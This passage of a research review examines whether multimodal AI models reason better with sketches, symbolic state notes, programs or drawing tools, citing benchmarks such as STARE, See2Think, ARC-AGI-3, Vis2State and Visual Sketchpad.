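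The table gives scores without and then with the supplied pictures. The first two columns show the percentage of correct answers. The other two show F1 scores, which combine the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true cases the model catches. Guessing scores about 50 on these two tasks.

| Solver | Flat shapes | 3D shapes | Cube folding | Tangrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.2 → 82.7 | 65.5 → 68.4 | 50.3 → 52.2 | 52.5 → 51.5 |
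| o1 | 81.8 → 87.7 | 67.9 → 71.6 | 51.3 → 53.4 | 55.3 → 53.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9 → 71.4 | 51.5 → 57.8 | 52.3 → 51.6 | 59.0 → 67.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 60.6 → 62.8 | 49.5 → 56.1 | 48.3 → 50.7 | 39.8 → 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 45.2 → 48.5 | 43.0 → 49.1 | 35.2 → 53.4 | 61.2 → 56.9 |
| People | 95.0 → 97.0 | 96.0 → 97.5 | 99.0 → 99.0 | 87.5 → 94.0 |

The human scores come from two undergraduates. Their accuracy was already high without the pictures, but the pictures made them 7.5 seconds faster on average and cut their time on cube folding from 15.4 seconds to 6.0. The models of 2024 and early 2025 mostly gained a few points on the shape tasks, where the pictures leave only one change to work out. On cube folding, most of them stayed close to chance even when the pictures showed the folding.

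Li and colleagues investigated why, using GPT-4o. It named the colours of the faces perfectly and was right 94.1% of the time about which faces touched, but only 57.4% of the time about whether a particular face had been folded yet. A series of pictures of a half-folded cube is not much use to a model that can't tell which faces are up. When shown the finished result instead, GPT-4o scored 100% on cube folding and 91.6% on tangrams, but the finished picture left hardly any of the problem to solve.

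Unlike MIRA's comparison, STARE also gives some of the steps in words without pictures. On tangrams, GPT-4o scored 62.4 on the question alone, 34.7 with the assembly steps described in words, and 51.5 with both the description and the pictures. Adding the pictures recovered more than half of the loss. The score on the question alone was high partly because a solver can get about 75% of these questions right just by adding up the areas of the pieces. The assembly steps seem to have led the model to abandon this shortcut and simulate the assembly instead, which it did badly. Averages like the one-point fall in the table can hide rises and falls of this size.

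*VisAidMath*, a 2024 benchmark of mathematics problems that call for visual aids, had already reported a similar result. GPT-4V did slightly worse when it was given the correct aids. *MentisOculi*, by Zeller and colleagues, and *VGAU-Diag* also gave oracle images to unified multimodal models, which allows a comparison with the images those models make themselves.

### Do models look at the drawing?

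A model might get a correct drawing and ignore it. One way to test this is to swap in a wrong drawing. If the score stays the same, the drawing wasn't affecting the answer.

*See2Think* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, o3, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B. The model requests a mark on the image, such as a highlighted object or an extra line, and software draws it and returns the picture. In the control condition, the software returned a natural-looking picture with a relevant error. The pictures in the normal condition were not oracle images, because the model chose the marks and the software sometimes drew them badly.

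On questions about three-dimensional scenes, the wrong pictures lowered the four models' average score from 63.6% to 50.0%, so the models were clearly using what they saw. But over all twelve kinds of question, the loss was only 0.9 to 4.5 points, and on geometry GPT-5.5 did better with the wrong pictures (55%) than with the normal ones (46%). Where a wrong drawing does so little harm, a right one probably wouldn't help much either, because the model is getting its answer from something other than the drawing.

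### Gaps that an oracle test could explain

Other benchmarks show that people do much better than models on problems that seem to need drawing, but don't establish why. *RBench-V* (Guo, Chu and colleagues, 2025) contains 803 questions in mathematics, physics, counting and games whose solutions involve changing the picture, for example by adding an auxiliary line. In 2025 the best model, o3, answered 25.8% correctly, while people answered 82.3% correctly. The gap could exist because models don't draw, but it could also exist because o3 misread the original pictures. Giving o3 pictures with the auxiliary lines already added would help to separate the two explanations.

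*StateSight* (Lin, August 2026) reports a similar gap with newer models. Its 900 computer-generated images are divided equally among three tasks: saying which face of a folded cube ends up opposite a marked one, counting the blocks in a tower when some are hidden, and counting the separate grey regions in a ten-by-ten grid.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite face of a cube | 59.3% | 53.3% | 80.8% |
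| Blocks in a tower | 33.3% | 18.7% | 68.8% |
| Grey regions in a grid | 28.3% | 7.3% | 64.3% |

The conditions were much harder for the models than for the people. Lin ran GPT-5.5 with reasoning turned off, low image detail and a 128-token output limit, and Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning turned off and a 64-token limit. The thirty human participants had no time limit and could zoom in, although they could not make scratch drawings. Most people take a while to count the regions in a grid, but the models had to give a number straight away. The scores are a fair measure of what these models can do without working anything out, but not of GPT-5.5's full ability in August 2026.

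Lin also asked for a written derivation on thirty items per task. GPT-5.5 scored 50.0%, 30.0% and 23.3% on the three tasks, no better than before, though thirty items are too few to detect a modest change. Of the 180 derivations from the two models, 64 led to correct answers. Automatic sorting attributed 72 of the others to a wrong reconstruction of the image and 41 to a wrong procedure. Some responses about grids stated the rule for connecting squares correctly but then connected the wrong squares.

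The benchmark comes with material for a proper oracle test. For each of the 900 items, Lin's program produces four intermediate pictures, such as the layers of a tower or a map of the connected squares, but Lin has not yet given them to any model. Anyone who does will have to hold back the pictures that reveal the answer. In the grid task, for example, the final picture numbers the regions, so the highest number is the answer.

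## Can written notes or a program stand in for a sketch?

A sketch records where everything is and makes some consequences easy to see. Written notes can also record positions, and a program can store them as data and calculate where each move leads. A model with these tools may not need to draw.

### Drawing with characters

Visualization-of-Thought, which Microsoft researchers published in 2024, is a prompt that tells a model to visualise the state after each reasoning step. GPT-4 responded by redrawing the puzzle in characters or emoji as it went. In the small maze with the tempting corridor, a model using this method would write the following after two moves up, with W for the walker:

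```
W . . . .
. # # # .
S . . # E
```

GPT-4 could then choose its next move from the cells around W. On navigation and tile-fitting puzzles, it mostly did better with this prompt than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. It also beat GPT-4V, the version that received the puzzles as pictures. But the grids GPT-4 drew often contained mistakes.

A model receives a text grid as one long sequence of characters rather than as a picture, so each cell is a full row away from the cell above it. Redrawing the grid also means copying every cell, which takes 15 characters in this maze and 4,096 on a 64-by-64 grid, so a model needs shorter notes for large grids.

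### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games on 64-by-64 grids, shows how much such notes can help. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC tests, launched it in March 2026. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that a model receives only the grid, in which each cell has one of 16 colours, and the list of legal actions. It has to work out what the objects are, how they behave and what counts as winning.

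The score compares the number of actions the model takes on each level with a baseline set by people playing the game for the first time. A score of 100% means that the model completed every level at least as efficiently as the baseline, so a model that solves a level by long trial and error scores low on it. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, which suggests the baseline is demanding.

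In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, the highest score at the time, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness called the Provider Adapter. The model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

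### What the two harnesses keep

With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next. When the conversation grows too long, the adapter replaces the older part with a summary, which is called compaction.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that the then-official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, which left room for at most about forty frames of 4,096 cells each. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score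 on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The table shows each run's score and its total cost to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
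|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

With the standard harness, the model needed a lot of reasoning at each move to make up for what it had lost, and it still did worse than with the adapter, where the level of effort hardly mattered. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none. That setting should leave little private reasoning to preserve, so the benefit probably came mostly from keeping the rest of the conversation, such as earlier frames, moves and comments.

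### What the notes contained

ARC Prize describes GPT-6 Astra's notes as compact symbolic models of each game. Astra wrote the game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 had done something similar in July, translating games into algebraic notation and coming up with equations for reflections.

An equation of this kind can replace a drawing completely. If a game has a vertical mirror at column $m$, an object in column $x$ has its reflection in column

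$$x' = 2m - x$$

With the mirror at column 20, an object in column 13 appears in column 27. A person would probably see the symmetry on the screen and judge the position by eye. The equation gives the exact column for every object and is much shorter than a redrawn grid.

### Programs that imitate the game

Some developers have gone further and had models write the rules as a program. In Schema, Zeng and colleagues' harness, the model first decides which parts of the grid are objects and which quantities describe them. It then writes a program that predicts how each action changes those quantities, and checks the predictions against the moves it has already played. Finally, it plans by trying moves inside the program. This form of lookahead suits the scoring well because simulated moves do not count as actions.

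Schema scored 98.98% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are somewhat generous because, when a game scored below 80, the researchers reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result.

NVIDIA (2026) reached 100% on the public games with Claude Opus 5. Its AVO system gives the model coding tools and a lasting memory, and a supervisor steps in when progress stalls. NVIDIA compares this with a 30% baseline for the model, but that appears to be the official score, from a separate, semi-private set of games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on that set and 13.3% on the public one, so the public games are probably easier, and AVO may have added a little less than the comparison suggests.

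Smaller open models have also done well with written records. ARC Prize gave its first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize, for entries submitted by the end of June, to a small model that plays by writing and running Python on the game state. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that save confirmed rules, ruled-out hypotheses and reusable scripts in files. Using an open Qwen model without internet access, this system scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. Saving ruled-out hypotheses may be especially useful. A lasting note that switches can't be picked up might have stopped GPT-6 Astra from repeatedly trying to pick them up in the MultiNet mazes.

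Memory and code do not guarantee a good score, though. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a version of the OpenClaw harness with both that scored 5.2% on the public games in May. DreamTeam, in which six agents share files and build a program that imitates the game, scored 38.1%. Both entries predate the stronger models of the summer, so their lower scores may be due as much to the models as to the harnesses.

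### Does the score belong to the model?

OpenAI's July results led to a dispute with ARC Prize over whether a test harness should keep a model's earlier reasoning. OpenAI argued that benchmarks rarely measure a model in isolation. It said it trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and keeps that reasoning in its own products, so a harness that discards it tests the models under conditions they were never meant for. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize responded that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons between models fair.

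TNW partly agrees with each side. The adapter uses documented features that any developer can call, but the 99.9% score came from an assembled system, not the model alone. TNW also notes that many reports, including its own, mistakenly compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses. The fair comparison is 62.7% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score.

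The gap has persisted in later models. The right-hand column below combines the adapter scores with figures from ARC Prize's *Results* table, which gives one score per model. The standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July, public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
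| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 in ARC Prize's table probably comes from an adapter. The table does not list the harness, but its figures for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 match the adapter scores that Faisal gives.

How much credit the model deserves for a score depends on what the harness contributes. The Provider Adapter contains no information about the games and no method for solving them. It only lets the model keep what it has already seen and thought. Without it, the model is like a person who has to hand in their rough paper after every move and may keep only a short summary. The 99.9% seems a reasonable measure of what GPT-6 Astra can do when it has a memory. Schema and AVO also supply a way of working, so their scores are a weaker measure of what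 the underlying models can do.

A good memory doesn't make up for a weak model either. GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning but scored only 38.3% on what were probably the easier games.

### From a picture to a program

In ARC-AGI-3, the model never has to read a picture, because each frame reaches it as text with one symbol per cell. *Vis2State*, a method published in November 2026, starts from the picture. The box-pushing example in which the model misread the flag's position comes from *Vis2State*.

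The model begins by inspecting the image with simple tools, which can enlarge a region, report the colour of a pixel, or outline every patch of one colour. It then writes down the state as a list of labelled values, in whatever format suits the puzzle. For a puzzle about pouring water between jugs, it wrote:

```
{"capacities": [11,9,8,4,3],
 "initial":    [1,1,8,3,1],
 "target":     [5,0,3,3,3]}
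```

Next, the model writes a program that receives these values but not the image. Here the program tries every legal pour, then every pour that could follow, until it reaches the target. One solution takes four pours: the second jug into the first, the third into the fifth, the fifth into the first, and the third into the fifth again. A solver who judged each move by its immediate effect might well avoid the third pour, because it empties a jug that already held the right amount, but the search tries it along with every other legal pour.

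After each run, the model receives the result or an error message. It can then look at the picture again, correct the state or fix the program. Because the state and the program are separate, the model can correct a misread wall without changing the search. It has at most 22 turns and 30 minutes per puzzle.

The researchers compared the full method with partial versions on four sets of multiple-choice puzzles, using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash throughout. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

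| Method | AlgoPuzzleVQA | VisualPuzzles | VisuLogic | PuzzleVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in words | 82.3 | 61.6 | 35.5 | 85.2 |
| Inspection tools only | 92.1 | 72.0 | 43.0 | 92.1 |
| Code only | 90.0 | 64.0 | 37.7 | 89.5 |
| Inspection tools and code | 96.9 | 73.5 | 43.1 | 91.7 |
| Vis2State | 97.8 | 75.0 | 49.1 | 93.3 |

Inspection tools helped more than code on all four sets, and on VisualPuzzles they helped about four times as much. The model seems to have had more trouble reading the picture than working out the moves. In one puzzle, it had to find how many swaps would restore a scrambled board of coloured tiles. Reasoning in words, it missed one of the six misplaced tiles and answered 4. After checking the colours, it found the sixth tile and correctly answered 5, without running any code.

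Several of the tools return an enlarged or marked copy of the original picture, so the model was not working from text alone. But no tool draws the puzzle after a move, and only the program keeps track of its state.

Requiring an explicit state added between about 1 and 6 points over free use of the same tools, but the model wrote 1.7 to 2.8 times as much text. To check that the programs used the state, the researchers changed some of its values so that a different answer became correct, and left the programs unchanged. The programs gave the new correct answer 98.0% of the time on AlgoPuzzleVQA and 93.5% on PuzzleVQA. This test only covers puzzles that the programs had already solved, but it suggests that they calculated their answers. It also means that if the model copies the picture into the state incorrectly, the program will calculate its answer from the incorrect values.

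### What a correct state can't fix, and what depends on it

Of the 1,709 questions that the model got wrong when reasoning in words, Vis2State corrected 971. It was best at correcting search and calculation mistakes, and fixed 97.7% of these on AlgoPuzzleVQA. Across all four sets, it corrected 55.4% of the perception mistakes and 50.8% of the mistakes in representing the problem or finding its rule. It also got wrong 245 questions that the model had answered correctly in words.

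AlgoPuzzleVQA consists of puzzles such as mazes, water jugs and the Tower of Hanoi, whose rules are clear and whose states are easy to write down. Vis2State scored 100% on 14 of the 18 puzzle types. On puzzles like these, a symbolic state and a search make a sketch unnecessary, and the near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest the same is true of games whose rules the model has to discover.

Any drawing can be written as coordinates, so one could argue that this extends to every visual puzzle. A program does make complicated shapes much easier to handle. For the tray of broken tiles, it could compare all 273 pairs of edges almost instantly and without mistakes. But it would need all 84 corner coordinates, which the model would have to read accurately from the picture.

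The results are weaker for less regular pictures. Vis2State raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash only from 37.7% to 39.8% in the Spatiality category of VisuLogic, a benchmark whose questions include folding and rotation. People scored 52.7%, and GLM-5.3-Flash stayed at 29.9%. The method helped more on the spatial questions in VisualPuzzles, where DeepSeek rose from 47.6% to 66.4%, but the median person scored 90%. On that benchmark's algorithmic questions, Vis2State raised DeepSeek to 92%, above the median person's 88%.

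GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, where the frames arrive as text, but solved few of the MultiNet mazes, which it had to read from pictures. The model wasn't told the rules in either test. The pictures may not be the only reason for the difference, because the MultiNet harness kept much less of the model's earlier work than the Provider Adapter does.

Strong models can play some games from pictures. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen. But FireRed takes place on a map of square tiles, and many guides explain its rules, so a player can describe most situations in a few words.

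A folded or rotated shape is harder to describe, and a mistake in the description is harder to notice. Vis2State's program can calculate where each corner of a rotated piece ends up, but it returns numbers, so the model cannot look at the rotated piece beside the original to check for mistakes.

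## Can a model sketch by writing code or using drawing tools?

A model that answers only in text can still make pictures by writing drawing code or calling a drawing tool. Software runs the request and returns the result to the model as a new image. The model then has to read a picture, rather than the numbers it would get from a program that only tracks a puzzle's state.

### The draw-and-look loop

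Hu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Sketchpad*, describe three steps that repeat. The model writes a thought, such as a plan to add a line to a diagram. It then takes an action, usually a short piece of Python code. The software runs the code and returns an observation, such as the redrawn diagram. If $c_t$ is everything the model has received and written by step $t$, $p_t$ the plan, $a_t$ the action and $o_{t+1}$ the observation, the next step starts from

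$$c_{t+1} = (c_t,\ p_t,\ a_t,\ o_{t+1})$$

Unlike ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the loop adds image vectors for each new picture, so the model can use the updated diagram. The loop ends when the model generates an answer.

In one school geometry problem, point A is on the upper of two parallel horizontal lines, and point C is directly below it on the lower line. Point E is between the lines, to the right of A and C. From left to right, AE slopes down from the upper line at 40 degrees, and CE slopes up from the lower line at 30 degrees. The task is to find angle AEC.

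The usual rules about parallel lines don't apply directly, because E is on neither line. The model plans to draw a third line through E, parallel to the other two. If it already has the code for the diagram, it only needs to add one instruction, the last one here:

```
plt.plot([-4, 1], [2.52, 2.52], "k")          # upper line
plt.plot([-4, 1], [-1.73, -1.73], "k")        # lower line
plt.plot([-3, 0, -3], [2.52, 0, -1.73], "k")  # A to E to C
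plt.plot([-4, 1], [0, 0], "r--")              # new line through E
```

The software returns the diagram with a dashed red line that splits the angle at E in two. The upper part equals the 40-degree angle at A and the lower part equals the 30-degree angle at C, because alternate angles between parallel lines are equal. The answer is 70 degrees.

The model might fail at any stage of the loop by choosing a useless line, writing code that crashes, putting the line in the wrong place or misreading the finished picture. It might also not need the picture. Anyone who thinks of adding a line through E has nearly solved this problem, and a strong model could finish it in words. A picture probably matters more when the solver has to look at it to find something out, such as what shape a set of lines makes.

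### Early systems

The 2023 system by Hsu and colleagues was an early version of the loop. GPT-3.5 drew diagrams, and a separate vision model, Pix2Struct, read them. Besides the network questions described earlier, the system was tested on finding the shortest chain of acquaintances between two people and on working out which fruits were left in a basket after several changes. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

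| Method | Networks | Acquaintances | Fruit basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 42 | 66 | 60 |
| GPT-3.5 with further training on the task | 88 | 90 | 100 |
| GPT-3.5 draws, Pix2Struct reads | 78 | 88 | 92 |
| GPT-3.5 draws, a person reads | 98 | 94 | 100 |

Drawing helped, but training GPT-3.5 on 5,000 examples of each task, without diagrams, helped more. As the last row shows, the weak point was Pix2Struct's reading of the diagrams, even after Hsu and colleagues had trained it on its own successful readings. Before that, when it had been trained only on general diagrams, it scored 10% to 16%. Each test had only fifty questions, so the two-point gap on acquaintances is a single question.

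By 2024, GPT-4o could sketch both by writing code and by using drawing tools. Without training it further, Hu and colleagues gave it descriptions of Python functions and let it choose which to use. For mathematics, the functions plotted graphs, networks and chess boards. For photographs, the model could call specialist vision models that drew boxes around objects, coloured in their outlines or shaded the scene by distance.

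| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum flow through a network | 25.0% | 66.3% |
| Result of a chess game from its final position | 61.1% | 81.2% |
| Whether two networks have the same structure | 50.8% | 65.3% |
| Small details in photographs | 66.0% | 80.3% |
| Relative distance in photographs | 71.8% | 83.9% |
| Geometry with auxiliary lines | 62.5% | 66.7% |

The gain averaged 12.7 points on seven mathematical tasks and 8.6 on seven tasks with photographs, but not all of it came from sketching. In the distance task, a specialist model estimated the distances, so GPT-4o mainly got help with perception. In the network task, the library that drew the network can also calculate the maximum flow exactly, which would make the drawing unnecessary.

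In geometry, where people most obviously draw, sketching helped GPT-4o solve only about one more problem in 24. GPT-4o also had an advantage because it received the code for each diagram and so knew the exact coordinates. It usually chose sensible auxiliary lines, matching the ones people drew 80% of the time.

The best evidence that looking at the pictures mattered is a comparison with VisProg, an earlier system in which the model writes its whole program in advance and can't change it after seeing an intermediate result. With GPT-4o, VisProg scored 32.4% on small details in photographs, about half of GPT-4o's score alone. A model that looks at its drawings as it works can notice that a box is around the wrong object and try something else.

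### Why drawing worked so well on some puzzles

Menon and colleagues, whose letter puzzle appeared at the start, told GPT-4o that it could write code for Matplotlib or Turtle, two Python drawing libraries, and that it should consider the picture before answering. They used no specialist tools. Their most dramatic results came from words written in five styles of ASCII art, which builds large letters out of typed characters.

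| Style | Reasoning in words | Drawing first |
|---|---|---|
| 3D | 0.0% | 92.1% |
| Basic | 0.0% | 78.0% |
| Dot matrix | 0.0% | 11.8% |
| Doh | 62.5% | 89.6% |
| Bubble | 100.0% | 42.1% |

When GPT-4o reasoned in words, it succeeded only on the two styles that contain the actual letters. Bubble puts each ordinary letter inside a ring of punctuation, and Doh builds a large m out of small m's. In the other three styles, the letters consist of slashes, brackets or 8s, so the solver has to recognize each letter by its shape. Drawing did worse than words on Bubble because the letters were already readable in the text, and making a picture added another chance for mistakes.

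GPT-4o also had to choose how to draw the word. When Menon and colleagues converted the typed characters straight into an image, it scored 22%, slightly less than with the text alone. It seemed to read the individual characters instead of the large letters they formed.

Another test gave directions across a map and asked what was at the end. In one example, the map has three hexagonal tiles, and the walker moves along their edges, finding an object at each corner. The moves are down-right (to a Chihuahua), down (to a dome), down-left, down, down-right, up-right, up and up-left. The last six moves go around a single tile and return to the dome. In a drawing, the final line ends at a corner already labeled as the dome. A solver working in words could also notice that the last six moves cancel out in pairs, but GPT-4o usually didn't.

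| Map | Reasoning in words | Drawing first |
|---|---|---|
| Hexagons | 8% | 61% |
| Triangles | 26% | 55% |
| Circle | 25% | 41% |
| Square grid turned by 45 degrees | 51% | 52% |
| Square grid | 98% | 50% |

On the square grid, drawing had the opposite effect and halved GPT-4o's score. The model rarely made mistakes when it reasoned in words, because positions on a square grid are easy to keep as pairs of numbers and the internet has a lot of text about such grids. The transcription load, which is low for a square grid, therefore seems to be a reasonable guide to when a sketch helped this model.

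Misreading was again the main weakness on a test of digits made of characters. Menon and colleagues judged that 75% of the errors came from misreading a clear picture, 21% from a poor picture and 4% from code that failed to run. GPT-4o named only 80.8% of the digits correctly even when it received the original images.

These puzzles suited drawing partly because the text of each one described a shape exactly, so GPT-4o only had to turn one exact description into another. A puzzle given as a picture, like the tray of broken tiles, is harder to redraw because any corner the model misreads ends up in the wrong place in the drawing.

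### Drawing during a search

Borazjanizadeh, Herzig and colleagues (2025) combined drawing with lookahead in *Visualizing Thought*, which shares its main title with Tversky's paper. Given a written planning problem, GPT-4o first invents a simple style of diagram for that kind of problem, tries several versions and picks the clearest. It then proposes four possible moves from each state. For each move, it describes the resulting state in words, lists the shape, size and position of every object, and writes Matplotlib code to draw them.

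GPT-4o checks each move by comparing the diagrams and descriptions before and after it, and checks whether the whole path could still reach the goal. It ranks the new states by how close they are to the goal and continues from the best four. If every candidate fails the checks, the search goes back to an earlier state.

On Blocksworld, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks, drawing raised GPT-4o's score from 35.5% to 90.2%. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 97.8% without drawing. On thirty harder problems with 10 to 20 blocks, GPT-4o with drawing solved 78% and o1-preview solved 24%. On five other kinds of planning problem, GPT-4o with drawing solved 33% to 50%, o1-preview solved 13% to 37%, and GPT-4o alone solved almost none.

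The researchers removed parts of the system and tested it on fifty Blocksworld problems to find out whether the drawings or the search accounted for its performance.

| Version | Solved |
|---|---|
| Full system | 90.2% |
| No diagrams | 58% |
| One move proposed per state instead of four | 52% |
| No backtracking | 62% |
| Drawing code included, but no picture | 24% |

Searching without diagrams and drawing with very little search each did clearly better than GPT-4o alone, and combining search with drawing did much better than either. The figures are only roughly comparable. Scores on fifty problems are multiples of 2%, so the 90.2% result probably comes from the full set of 500.

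In the last row, the code contains the position of every block, so the picture adds no information and the two are what Larkin and Simon call informationally equivalent. Yet GPT-4o did worse with the code than with no diagram, and far better with the picture. The researchers think the extra code distracted it. That may be right, but it would mean that a picture helps partly because it presents the state compactly.

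The method was slow. Even a simple Blocksworld problem took five to eight minutes and about 39 generated states, and the harder kinds needed up to 244 states on average. Later models no longer seem to need it for such problems, since Gemini 3 Flash did very well on its own on tasks from PlanBench, the source of the 500 Blocksworld problems.

### Tools help some models and not others

*Beyond Seeing* (Guo, Tyagi and colleagues, 2025) introduced VisualToolBench, which tests whether models can manipulate images as well as look at them. It has 1,204 tasks in areas such as medicine, finance and sport, many with photographs that are hard to read without editing. A model can call six tools, the most important of which runs Python code that crops, edits or enhances an image and returns the result. An answer passes only if it meets every requirement that the task's author marked as critical.

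In October 2025, the best model, GPT-5 with extended thinking, passed 18.68% of the tasks. The score was low partly because the researchers kept only tasks that at least two of three leading models had failed. By late November 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *VisualToolBench (VTB)* page with 44.77%, ahead of GPT-5.4 with 29.17% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 28.97%. The leaderboard had no results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

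When the researchers took the tools away, GPT-5's performance dropped by 11–14%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's improved by 2.7%. OpenAI's o3 made more tool calls than GPT-5 (16,116 against 10,212) but scored lower. The people who wrote the tasks typically needed fewer than five calls to solve one. Scale Labs attributes 70–82% of the failures to misperceiving the image, so a model that crops the right region may still misread what is in it.

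Tasks that need several image tools in a row are also difficult. *VTC-Bench* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, March 2026) tested models on such tasks and reported a top score of 51%, by Gemini 3 Pro. Both benchmarks mostly test whether a model can get more information out of an existing picture, which is a narrower skill than drawing a new one.

### Where the loop breaks

*See2Think*, the July 2026 study that returned corrupted pictures to models, also measured each stage of the loop. Yan and colleagues collected 100 problems in each of twelve categories, including geometry, chemistry, computer-generated 3D scenes and everyday photographs. To select problems that depend on the picture, they had one model describe each image in detail and another try to answer from the description alone. They dropped any problem that the second model solved in at least three of five attempts.

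Four models attempted all 1,200 problems under four conditions. In the first, they reasoned in words about the original picture. In the second, they could also propose marks but received no new picture. In the third, the full loop, software drew the marks and returned the new picture. The fourth was the same loop with corrupted pictures.

| Model | Words only | Marks proposed but not drawn | Marks drawn | Corrupted drawings |
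|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 48.0% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
| o3 | 43.5% | 40.8% | 43.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0% | 58.2% | 56.2% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7% | 37.2% | 35.7% | 34.8% |

o3 was the only model that did best with the drawings, and it solved just three more problems out of 1,200 than it did in words alone. GPT-5.5 lost the most, especially in geometry, where it solved 81% of problems in words, 60% when it could only propose marks and 46% when the software drew them. More than half of that drop occurred without any picture, so the instructions were probably part of the cause. Both the proposing and drawing conditions made the model write one step at a time, and the drawing condition also required a mark in the first step.

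To see which stage failed, Yan and colleagues had GPT-5.4 identify the most important mark in each of the 4,800 full-loop solutions and score it 0, 0.5 or 1 on three criteria. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest of the four models' average scores.

| Question | Average score |
|---|---|
| Was the mark relevant to the problem? | 0.96–0.99 |
| Did the drawing match the request? | 0.59–0.63 |
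| Did the later reasoning use the drawing? | 0.69–0.87 |

The models nearly always chose a sensible mark, but only 29% of the drawings matched the request completely. In one 3D scene, the mark landed on the wrong object. Yan and colleagues call faithful drawing the clearest bottleneck. Two people who checked 240 of the solutions found at least 93% of GPT-5.4's judgements on each question partly or fully reasonable. They disagreed about how exact the scores for matching the request were, with one fully accepting 84% and the other 57%. This disagreement matters little because the gap between choosing a mark and drawing it is so large.

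Better drawing software would probably not raise the scores very far, though. Yan and colleagues compared each solution that used drawn marks with the same model's attempt without them. In 3D scenes, completely wrong drawings turned 6.4% of answers from wrong to right and 15.7% from right to wrong. Fully correct drawings turned 8.5% from wrong to right and 8.2% from right to wrong, so they did much less harm but brought almost no net benefit. On flat diagrams, even correct drawings turned slightly more answers wrong than right.

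One reason may be that the available marks mostly label, enlarge or connect things already in the picture. A line through E in the geometry problem creates new angles, and a redrawn board shows a new position. But a box around a bus only shows where the bus is, and a strong model may be able to locate it without the box.

In 3D scenes, corrupted pictures lowered scores by 15.5 points on problems where GPT-5.4 judged that the model's reasoning had clearly used the drawing, and by 3.5 points where it judged that the reasoning had ignored the drawing. On flat diagrams and real-world scenes, the average score hardly changed. Corrupted pictures still changed between 33% and 54% of each model's answers, often from one wrong answer to another, though some answers would also change if the same model tried again.

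These results may understate the effect of a convincing wrong picture, because only 68 of the 120 corrupted pictures that people checked met all the requirements, such as being plausible and misleading in a way that affected the problem. On those 68, accuracy fell from 42.6% to 33.8%.

Feeding a model's drawings back to it can hurt as well as help. If a drawing is wrong and the model relies on it, the model can do worse than it would have done by looking at the original. Drawing with code avoids part of this problem because Matplotlib puts a line exactly at the coordinates it is given, but the model can still choose the wrong coordinates.

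### How well models draw now

*Blueprint-Bench* (Petersson, Backlund and colleagues, September 2025) tested whether models could turn photographs of an apartment into a floor plan. Most did no better than a random baseline, and letting agents look at their drawings and refine them did not improve the results.

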